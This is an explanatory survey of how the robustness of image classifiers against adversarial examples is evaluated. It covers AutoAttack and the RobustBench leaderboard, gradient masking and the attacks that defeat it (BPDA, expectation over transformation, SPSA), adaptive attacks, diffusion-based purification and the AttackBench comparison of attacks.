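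Croce and Hein call the ensemble parameter-free. The user supplies only the network, the distance measure and ε, because they fixed the other settings, such as APGD's first step of 2ε, once for all datasets, networks and threat models. Earlier papers had evaluated their defences badly even when they tried to follow the published guidelines. Croce and Hein blame the lack of a test that works without tuning for each new defence. People who have just built a defence also have little incentive to search for the attack settings that break it.

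### The re-evaluation of 2020

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Of the 49 that always gave the same answer to the same input, AutoAttack left 48 with lower accuracy than the original papers had reported. (The paper's introduction mentions two exceptions, or one with a version of AutoAttack that takes slightly more computation, but the results show only one.) The median reduction was 3.9 percentage points, but the reduction was more than 10 points on 13 models and more than 30 on eight. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not reductions this large.

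These five defences show how differently the four attacks can behave. The first four are for CIFAR-10 and the last is for MNIST.

| Defence by | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 52.81% | 55.70% | 52.85% | 53.28% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
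| Chan and colleagues | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 64.25% | 30.50% | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Only the defence by Qin and colleagues kept its reported robustness. They had tested it with 180 restarts of a PGD variant at 200 iterations each, and AutoAttack came within three images in 10,000 of their result with far less computation. AutoAttack completely broke the network by Pang and colleagues, although an evaluator who used only APGD on cross-entropy would have reported nearly 90% robust accuracy. A version of the same defence with adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, kept 43.48% robust accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 defences in the study used variations of adversarial training, but the most robust MNIST network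 was trained so that its robustness could be proved.

Any one of the attacks can fail badly when used alone:

| Attack | Models on which it beat the reported figure, out of 49 | Largest shortfall against the best of the four |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 | under 12 points |
| FAB | 39 | 59 points |
| Square | 17 | 70 points |

Targeted APGD alone brought robust accuracy to within 0.3 points of the full ensemble's result on 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255. On the other six, the full ensemble left accuracy between 0.65 and 4.26 points lower, and the original papers had overstated the accuracy of all six by at least 23 points. The other three attacks are therefore most useful on the networks whose original evaluations were least accurate. On MNIST, by contrast, Square Attack was the strongest of the four on eight of nine networks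 and tied for strongest on the ninth.

The gap between ordinary PGD and AutoAttack still appears in recent work. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

### The rules of RobustBench

AutoAttack has become the usual test largely through RobustBench, a leaderboard that began as a continuation of Croce and Hein's results list. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, published in September 2026, still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. The maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted network themselves, at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 on ImageNet. They temporarily accept some entries without a copy of the network, but mark them as unverified.

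Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, exclude three kinds of defence:

- Networks whose gradients are zero for most inputs, for example because they round the pixel values first. Gradient attacks fail on these, and gradient-free attacks are generally weaker.
- Networks that use randomness when they classify. The noise makes gradients unreliable, and since the answer can change from one run to the next, robust accuracy no longer means the same thing.
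- Networks that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Computing gradients through the solver is very difficult or very expensive.

They argue that such defences often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and that no fixed attack works reliably across them. Each defence needs its own attack, which takes time to design and can't be standardised. They accept that excluding these defences may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears. The exclusion also means that AutoAttack's record on the leaderboard comes from networks on which it had a good chance of working.

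AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even an eligible network. The first known case was a k-winners-take-all network for CIFAR-10 by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the largest values in each layer. Its output jumps as the input changes, so gradients are a poor guide for attacks. FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack did much better than either form of APGD. All four attacks together left 18.50% accuracy. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

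They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack uses only the network's output scores, so it has less information than the gradient attacks and shouldn't find much that they missed. But the warning doesn't prove that something is wrong with the gradients. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack lowered accuracy two points further than any of the gradient attacks did, yet the ensemble's result of 88.50% was close to the 88.18% that Gowal and colleagues had reached with far more computation.

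The absence of a warning proves even less, because the test compares Square Attack with the gradient attacks and so can't detect a network on which both do badly.

When someone finds a stronger attack on a listed network, RobustBench keeps the accuracy measured with AutoAttack and shows the new, lower accuracy beside it as the "best known" robust accuracy. It ranks the network by the lower figure.

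### The current leaders

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was a very large network from a 2024 paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Its training set included 300 million synthetic images. The network classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. The leader in late 2020 had 65.87% under AutoAttack, about eight points lower.

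In May 2026, the most robust ImageNet network on Croce and colleagues' download list, which leaves out a few leaderboard entries, was a Swin-L (a large image transformer) trained with a method called MIMIR. It classified 78.62% of unaltered images correctly and 59.68% under attack at ε = 4/255. The second network classified 59.56% correctly under attack, a difference of six images out of the 5,000 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. The order of the two could easily depend on which vulnerable images the attack happened to miss.

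### What later attacks found

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of April 2026, 16 of the 99 entries had a best known accuracy below the AutoAttack figure. For the other 83, the two figures were the same. AutoAttack may have found an adversarial example for every image that has one, or there may be stronger attacks that nobody had reported. Twelve of the 16 lower figures came from the papers that proposed the networks, which suggests that outsiders don't often submit new attacks.

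For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the further reductions in accuracy are tiny. Eleven of the 16 entries are networks of this kind whose developers had added MultiTargeted to AutoAttack, which lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 points, or one to 13 images out of 10,000. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, MALT lowered two entries by 0.01 and 0.06 points. Adaptive Auto Attack's average gain over nearly 50 defences was similar, at 0.1 points. These attacks differ in their losses, starting points and choice of targets, so it is somewhat reassuring that none of them lowered accuracy much further.

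MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with a more accurate but less robust one, lost 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 on CIFAR-100 under an attack adapted to it. The large reductions are all on networks with an unusual component:

| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Best known for the network it modifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
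| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, smaller network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, larger network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |

Developers add the MeanSparse operator to a network after training. It removes small variations of the network's internal features around their average, and the gradient can vanish where it does so. The stronger attack replaced the operator's gradient with a usable approximation and then ran APGD as before. A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. To attack a network with this block, the evaluator ran APGD on the original network without it, then tried the resulting images on the network with the block.

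In all four cases where the original network is available for comparison, AutoAttack scored the modified network 1.0 to 4.7 points above the original, while the stronger attacks scored it 0.4 to 2.4 points below. The MeanSparse version of the leading CIFAR-10 network would be first on the leaderboard if AutoAttack decided the ranking, but RobustBench lists it second, behind the network it was meant to improve. An error of two points is larger than the improvement that most new papers claim, though it is small compared with the collapses of 2020.

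The successful attacks on MeanSparse and the neural ODE block also needed no new optimiser or loss. They used APGD, which is already part of AutoAttack, but changed where its gradients came from. To make that change, someone had to examine the defence and work out what was blocking the gradient, a step that a fixed ensemble leaves out.

These few entries don't give a failure rate for AutoAttack on unusual networks, because people are more likely to attack an entry that looks suspicious, and other entries with odd components may have received less scrutiny. The k-winners-take-all figure may be far too high. RobustBench notes that a separate evaluation, using an attack designed for the defence, found 0.16% robust accuracy on a different network of the same type.

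### Does a standard test invite overfitting?

If everyone uses the same test, developers will tend to keep the designs that do well on it, which can cause a problem even if nobody cheats. Suppose two designs both have a true robust accuracy of 70%, and AutoAttack overestimates one by 0.1 points and the other by 3. A developer who compares their scores will choose the second and publish it as an improvement of nearly 3 points. Over many designs and papers, this favours networks whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates. The MeanSparse and neural ODE results fit this pattern, though they don't show how their developers arrived at the designs.

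Croce and colleagues had this risk in mind when they invited outside attacks on the leaderboard's models. They also point out that attacks can overfit to the networks they are tested on. For years, researchers tested new attacks mainly on public networks from Mądry and colleagues and from the TRADES group, where the best attacks differ by only a few hundredths of a point. An attack that gains 0.03 points there may be no better on other networks.

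Some papers rely on the variety of attacks in AutoAttack to protect against misleading gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that such gradients are unlikely to have inflated its results, because the ensemble includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients. This is reasonable for a standard network with adversarial training, like the one the paper tests. It would have been wrong for the k-winners-take-all network, where Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks but left accuracy more than twice as high as it did with more restarts.

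### One ε at a time

A leaderboard figure describes a network at a single ε. Two networks with the same accuracy at 8/255 can differ at 2/255, and rankings can change with ε. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* therefore reports AutoAttack results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. AutoAttack allows this, but each value needs a separate run.

A large ε can also make the test useless for comparing weak networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. The paper used a simpler attack for its main results to keep differences between the networks visible. But some of those differences may reflect how well each network resists a weaker attack rather than how robust it is. Keeping the strong attack and lowering ε would separate the networks without this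 problem.

### The cost of running it

Because AutoAttack stops working on an image once one attack succeeds, it needs the least computation on the least robust networks. Melamed and colleagues counted 9,727 passes per surviving image, so the 7,371 images that survive on the leading CIFAR-10 entry would alone need about 72 million. Square Attack accounts for more than half of those passes, but on an ordinary adversarially trained network it rarely breaks images that the other attacks missed, and it serves mainly as a check on the gradients.

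A full run on only 1,024 images took several hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for the multi-scale classifier in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). During development, the paper used 128 images and just the two APGD attacks. This smaller test is a sensible way to catch a bad idea early, but its standard error is about four percentage points when accuracy is near 70%.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the iterations from 100 to 40. The resulting accuracies are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. A weak attack misses more images on some networks than on others, so testing every network in the same way doesn't ensure a fair comparison, though the paper argues that it does. Half a point is also more than the 0.38 points between the fourth and fifth CIFAR-10 entries on the leaderboard.

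Putting more computation into the same kind of test doesn't help much either. The larger version of AutoAttack adds untargeted DLR and untargeted FAB. On the main network in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), it raised the success rate by only 0.08 percentage points and took more than five times as much computation as the standard version. An evaluator would probably learn more by using that time to study how the defence works and design an attack for it.

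### A minimal test

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack, and the evidence since 2020 supports using it that way. A network that fails AutoAttack isn't robust. If an ordinary adversarially trained network passes, its measured robust accuracy is probably within a few tenths of a percentage point of what other strong attacks would find. The same can't be assumed for a network with a new component that might interfere with gradients, so it also needs an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defence.

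Croce and colleagues, who maintain RobustBench, say they will replace AutoAttack if another parameter-free attack consistently beats it on a wide range of models with a similar amount of computation. They had not replaced it by April 2026, but they have become slightly more cautious about what a fixed test can do. In late 2020, they wrote that, with restrictions on the models, one could estimate robustness accurately "without adaptive attacks". They later changed this to "mostly without adaptive attacks".

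## What happens when a defence hides or randomises its gradients?

Tuning an attack makes better use of the gradient, but it can't replace a gradient that is missing or wrong. Some of the most inflated robustness figures come from defences with this problem. To correct these figures, evaluators had to change how the attack computes its gradient or use an attack that doesn't need one.

### A classifier that rounds its input

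Suppose a defence rounds every colour value in an image to the nearest tenth, and a simple classifier averages the rounded values and makes an error whenever the average exceeds 0.55. The margin loss is the average minus 0.55. Every value in the original image is 0.52, which rounds to 0.5, so the margin loss is −0.05. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can raise every value to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and makes the margin loss +0.05.

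PGD never finds this adversarial example. Rounding is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, which makes the gradient of any loss the attacker chooses zero too. The image therefore stays the same at any step size, and momentum and Adam don't help because they only average zeros. Restarts do change the image by adding random noise, but with 3,072 colour values, the average of the rounded values stays very close to 0.52. Reaching 0.55 would take a shift of about 25 standard deviations.

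In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) solve the problem with a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). To get a gradient, a forward pass computes the network's output, then a backward pass multiplies derivatives from the output back to the pixels. BPDA keeps the rounding in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a similar function that has a useful derivative. The simplest replacement returns its input unchanged, so its derivative is 1.

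In the example, every entry of the gradient is now positive. The first step of 0.02 moves the values from 0.52 to 0.54, which still rounds to 0.5. The second moves them to 0.56, which fools the classifier. The approximate gradient can't cause a false success, because the attack checks each altered image on the real classifier, including the rounding.

### Three causes and their remedies

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design. They distinguish three causes:

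| Gradients | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A step without a useful derivative, or numerical error | BPDA |
| Stochastic | Random choices each time the classifier runs | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | A very long computation, such as an optimisation loop | Reparameterisation |

Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws of a defence's random choices. Suppose one pixel's gradient is normally distributed across those draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign only 54% of the time, while the average of 100 draws has it 84% of the time. Extra restarts are a poor substitute for averaging, because every run still follows gradients that are mostly noise.

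Long computations can make gradients vanish or explode because the backward pass multiplies one derivative for each step. Two hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and two hundred factors of 1.1 to about 190 million. Some defences run a long loop to replace the input with a similar image that a generative model could have produced. Reparameterisation avoids differentiating through the loop by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged. The attacker can then search over z using gradients through h and the classifier.

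Athalye and colleagues tested these remedies on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially. For four of the seven, the designers' figures compare with the new ones as follows:

| Defence | What it does to the image | Reported accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Turns each colour value into a row of 0s and 1s | 50% | 0% |
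| Input transformations, ImageNet | Compresses or rebuilds it, sometimes with random choices | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Changes its size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Moves it towards images that a generative model finds likely | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce their accuracy below what the original papers claimed.

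The evidence for reparameterisation is the weakest of the three. PixelDefend runs a long computation, but the successful attack on it used BPDA. The attack on Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest match it can find among a generator's outputs, only partly succeeded. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among those outputs, so a perfect version of the defence would have left them unchanged and failed. The real version altered them because its search is imperfect, so they went back to BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

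Some of the designers replied. One of the seven methods detects adversarial examples, and its designers said they hadn't intended it as a defence. The input transformations' designers said that one of the transformations, which rebuilds the image from patches of clean images, might hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

Masked gradients can also weaken adversarial training. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but BPDA lowered it to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. The network with the encoding had learned from examples that a weak attack could find, so it had no protection against the examples which that attack missed.

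### Searching without a gradient

Uesato and colleagues exposed similar failures with an attack that only needs the classifier's outputs. It uses an old optimisation method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates a slope by trying small changes:

1. Draw a random pattern v that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel.
2. Compute the loss at x + δv and at x − δv, for a chosen distance δ.
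3. Divide the difference by 2δ and multiply by v to get an estimate of each pixel's gradient.
4. Average the estimates from many patterns, take a step and project the result back into the threat model.

In a one-pixel version of the rounding example with δ = 0.05, SPSA compares 0.57, which rounds to 0.6, with 0.47, which rounds to 0.5. The estimated slope is 1, the same as BPDA's. With δ = 0.01, both points round to 0.5 and the estimate is zero, so δ has to be large enough for the two points to round to different values.

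The method needs many queries because every pixel changes at once, so the effects of the other pixels add noise to each pixel's estimate. In the rounding example, which has 3,072 values, getting the sign of a given gradient entry right 95% of the time takes about 8,300 patterns, or 16,600 queries, for one step. An attack can make progress with less accurate steps, but Uesato and colleagues still describe gradient-free methods as orders of magnitude less efficient than using gradients.

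SPSA lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet defence based on JPEG compression from 15% to 0% at ε = 2/255. On PixelDefend, it lowered accuracy from 75% to 10% at ε = 8/255. Athalye and colleagues had lowered accuracy to 9% on their version of PixelDefend with a very different method, so neither PixelDefend result is likely to depend on a quirk of the attack.

Uesato and colleagues broke some defences without SPSA. The image-cleaning ImageNet defence mentioned earlier used an ordinary differentiable network, but its designers had tested it only with images made by attacking the classifier alone. Running PGD through both the network and the classifier was enough to break it. Uesato and colleagues attacked random resizing by taking gradient steps over fresh random draws, which lowered accuracy from 36% to about 1%.

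They also ran SPSA on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where they didn't expect masking. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA broke only 0.2% of images that PGD had missed. A gradient-free attack is therefore a useful check for masking, but it is usually weaker than PGD when the gradient is sound.

### Logit pairing and misleading gradients

A gradient attack can miss adversarial examples even when the network's gradient is exact at every point, because the loss may rise and fall so often within the ball that most runs stop at a low peak. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training networks to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial example. They reported that this raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two methods that need less computation: clean logit pairing,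 which pairs unaltered images, and logit squeezing, which penalises large logits.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained networks with logit pairing methods and attacked each network on 1,000 random test images. For MNIST, they kept ε at 0.3 but increased PGD's step size from 0.01 to about 0.2 after a grid search.

| MNIST network | 40 short steps, 1 start | 200 long steps, 1 start | 200 long steps, 10,000 starts |
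|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The low-compute defences had made adversarial examples hard to find without removing many of them. Tuning and restarting the attack worked here because the gradient still carried some information, but the strongest attack took two million gradients per image, 50,000 times as many as the default. For some images, only a rare starting point led to a high loss. SPSA, which doesn't use the network's gradient, did worse with one start than tuned PGD with one start, leaving 54.1% accuracy on the logit-squeezing network. Dropping the gradient therefore doesn't solve the problem of a loss with many peaks.

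Adversarial logit pairing was harder to judge. Under the strongest attack, it lowered accuracy by 2.3 points when the rest of the training used only adversarial examples, as in the table, but raised it by 1.7 points when half the training images were unaltered. On a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a network that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the method may add some robustness, but much less than its designers had claimed.

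### Attacks built for one defence

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had been tested this way. They substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen using only known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those used in the original tests.

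Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its designers used BPDA to get past the reconstruction but didn't average over the random deletions. Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at each step, and the accuracy of the version without adversarial training fell from 35% to 15%.

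Their attack on the k-winners-take-all defence, which AutoAttack had also struggled with, changed how the gradient was computed. The version they tested keeps only the largest tenth of each layer's values, so its output jumps as the input changes. The gradient is correct between two jumps but gives little information about the output beyond them. The defence's designers had tested it partly with transfer attacks from a separately trained network, and they had run PGD for only 20 to 40 steps.

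Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image before each step. This is the same idea as EOT, although the network isn't random. Averaging largely cancels the effects of individual jumps and leaves the broader slope. After 100 steps, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%, the figure RobustBench cites. Adversarial training alone would have left a network of this type with over 40%, so adding the defence had removed almost all the benefit of that training. The same averaging would fail on the rounding example, because the gradient is zero everywhere between the jumps and so the average would be zero too.

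Attacking asymmetrical adversarial training required a different loss. This defence trains a separate detector for each class. An ordinary classifier chooses a class, and the detector for that class then accepts or rejects the image. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to withstand their attacks. The designers' own attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. If the classifier had mistaken a dog for a cat, the attack could use its remaining steps to raise the truck detector's score, even though only the cat detector could accept the image.

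The new attack first fixes a target class t. It raises t's logit until the classifier predicts t by a small margin, then raises the score of t's detector. Like MultiTargeted, it runs once for each wrong class. With the detectors set to reject 5% of unaltered images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Doubling the number of steps and using ten restarts lowered it by only about one more point. The defence's gradients were sound, but its designers' adaptive attack had optimised the wrong quantity.

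Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to the designers of all thirteen defences. One group didn't respond, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. That conclusion now looks too strong, because the automated search described earlier did well against some defences. But the search combines parts that people have already invented, so when breaking a defence takes a new idea, a person still has to supply it.

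### Masking that nobody intended

One of the thirteen defences masked its gradients accidentally, because of how it was programmed. It combined several networks, each trained to output one digit of a binary code for the correct class. To compute the loss, the code squashed each output to a value between 0 and 1, took a logarithm, applied softmax and took another logarithm. These operations are harmless in theory but numerically unstable.

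The paper reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031, but also nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image grey. It presented the falling accuracy at large ε as evidence that the defence did not mask its gradients. Tramèr and colleagues brought accuracy at ε = 0.031 below 20% by removing the squashing step and the logarithm before softmax and switching to the margin loss. Targeting each wrong class from five starting points brought it below 5%.

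Training can have a similar effect without any unusual code. Label smoothing, a common technique, trains a network to be less confident by setting the target probability for the correct class below 1 and sharing the rest among the other classes. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) combined it with a low-compute form of adversarial training that adds large random noise to each image and then takes one FGSM step. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD.

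Naseer and colleagues' network had 0% robust accuracy without label smoothing. It had about 75% when the smoothed labels gave the correct class a target of 0.25 and each of the others about 0.08. The 75% figure can't be trusted, since it would put a small ResNet-18 ahead of the very large network that led RobustBench in April 2026. The effect of label smoothing was much smaller when they trained with ten attack steps instead of one.

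They explain it by arguing that smoothed labels always give weaker gradients during training, which leaves the loss too flat near the training images. Smoothed labels don't always do this, because if a network already gives the correct class a probability of 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is zero with ordinary labels but not with smoothed ones. Another plausible reason is that training towards these targets puts the correct logit only about 1.1 above the others, and very small logits weaken attacks on cross-entropy. The experiment doesn't depend on either explanation.

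Naseer and colleagues suspect gradient masking in published defences that use label smoothing. One of these, Feature Scatter, lost 14 points of accuracy when PGD used better starting points. They note that such defences generally pass the usual tests for masking.

TRADES, one of the most widely used forms of adversarial training, can also produce masked gradients. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that it sometimes yields networks whose robustness PGD overestimates. The paper linked this to the method's resemblance to logit pairing, as TRADES penalises differences between a network's outputs on an image and on a perturbed copy. According to Talluri's later summary in *AUTO-ART* (2026), the problem depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the weight of the penalty. The public TRADES network discussed earlier wasn't a severe case, since MultiTargeted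 came within 3.5 points of its listed accuracy. But a sound result for one TRADES network doesn't carry over to another trained with different settings.

### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purification combines several of these difficulties. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. A defence such as DiffPure adds noise to the input to try to mask the attacker's changes, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise and passes the cleaned image to a classifier. The result is random, and the gradient has to pass through dozens of denoising steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against these defences to vanishing or exploding gradients, randomness and the memory needed to store every step.

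Early evaluations of diffusion-based purification avoided the full gradient or approximated it. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) noted that evaluations of most of these defences treated BPDA as the strongest adaptive attack. BPDA replaces part of a defence with a simpler function when computing gradients. This works well for rounding, but replacing a whole purifier with a function that returns its input discards all information about how the purifier responds to the attacker's changes. The DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

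*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) instead computed the exact gradient through every step and averaged it over the randomness. To save memory, it stored only some intermediate results and recomputed the others. DiffPure and a similar defence, GDMP, did worse than their designers had claimed. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own purification defence, tested DiffPure in much the same way and judged the heavy computation worthwhile. With 100 denoising steps, 20 random draws and 100 attack steps, attacking one image takes 200,000 runs of the diffusion model, not counting the backward passes.

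Evaluators therefore have a reason to use fewer draws. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) tested its defence with five draws per step. In the earlier example with a mean gradient of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, averaging five draws gives the right sign only 59% of the time.

In 2025, Kassis and colleagues argued that the usual evaluations of diffusion-based purification defences had two faults. According to Talluri's summary, the evaluations computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps and scored each altered image on a single purification run. With both faults corrected, the robustness of these defences collapsed, even when the defence purified the image several times and took a majority vote. Talluri adds that a separate study, DiffHammer, reached the same conclusion.

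Suppose an altered image fools the defence in 10% of purification runs. A test that scores one run has a 90% chance of counting the defence as robust on that image. If the attacker can submit the image 20 times, the defence has about a 12% chance of being right every time. If the defence instead takes a majority vote over many runs, it will almost always be right on this image, so the attacker needs a change that works in more than half of the runs. Anyone reporting a robustness figure for a random defence therefore has to state how many attempts the attacker gets and how the defence combines its runs.

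Kassis and colleagues also released DiffBreak, which includes an attack whose smooth, low-frequency changes are hard to remove by denoising. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack left DiffPure-EDM, a version of DiffPure, with 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attack limits how different the image looks, not how much each pixel changes, so this result doesn't measure DiffPure's robust accuracy at ε = 8/255.

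*TARO* proposes a new purification defence and reports that it remains substantially more robust under the same attack, with gradients averaged over 20 draws. The paper also reports that the defence resisted adversarial examples created on DiffPure-EDM. This second test adds little, because the image-cleaning defence that Uesato and colleagues reduced to 0% had also withstood examples made on a different model. The first test is more informative, but the defence's designers ran it themselves, and most of the defences in this section had also passed their designers' own evaluations.

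## How close do the best attacks come to the true worst case?

Researchers discovered most of the failures described so far by building stronger attacks, and even stronger attacks might find more. Evaluators can estimate how much more in two ways. They can pool the results of as many attacks as possible, which works on any network but gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. They can also use a program called a verifier to determine exactly whether an image has an adversarial example, but this is practical only for networks that are small or specially trained.

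### Pooling a hundred implementations

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) took the first approach on a large scale. They tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. The implementations came from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, with forward and backward passes counted separately, so ordinary PGD got about 1,000 steps.

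Some attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, while others search inside a ball of fixed radius ε. To compare the two kinds, AttackBench runs each fixed-radius attack at ten values of ε. For ℓ∞ attacks, it starts at 1/255, doubles or halves ε until it has one value where the attack succeeds and one where it fails, and then narrows the range between them. This leaves PGD about 100 steps at each value.

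The benchmark records the smallest successful change that each attack found for each image, and from these sizes it draws the attack's curve of robust accuracy against ε. It also draws a pooled curve, using the smallest change that any of the attacks found for each image. The pooled curve stands in for the unknown truth, and each attack gets a score called optimality:

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the pooled curve)

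Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the smallest ε at which the pooled curve reaches zero, and both areas cover ε from 0 to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds has a flat curve with an area of ρ·ε₀ under it, so it scores 0. An attack that matches the pooled result on every image scores 1, or 100%.

Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the attacks find these smallest changes, in units of 1/255:

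| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks pooled | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Attack A | 2 | 5 | 6 | none found |

The pooled curve reaches zero at 8, so ε₀ is 8 and ρ·ε₀ is also 8. When the network classifies every unaltered image correctly, the area under a curve is the average of the sizes in its row, counting any size that is missing or above ε₀ as ε₀. The area is 5 for the pooled curve and 5.25 for attack A, so attack A's optimality is (8 − 5.25)/(8 − 5), or 92%.

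At ε = 4/255, however, the pooled attacks leave 50% robust accuracy and attack A leaves 75%. So an attack can have a high optimality score and still greatly overestimate robustness at one ε. Failing on image 4 does not lower attack A's score, because the score weights each image by how far its smallest known change lies below ε₀. The score therefore depends mostly on the images that are easiest to break, while robust accuracy at a fixed ε depends on the images whose smallest change is close to that ε.

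### Which attacks came closest

Targeted APGD had the highest score for ℓ∞ changes on both datasets. The table gives scores for the best implementation of each of four attacks, averaged over the networks. BIM, the basic iterative method, is an early form of PGD, and PDPGD is a newer attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
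| Targeted APGD | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| APGD | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| BIM | 94.6 | 98.0 |
| PDPGD | 90.8 | 98.2 |

No attack scored 100 under any distance measure, so even the best attacks missed smaller changes that some other attack found. The ImageNet scores may be higher partly because each attack was compared with the best results from a smaller pool. Cinà and colleagues pooled 33 implementations of ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 but only ten on ImageNet, where they left out some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10.

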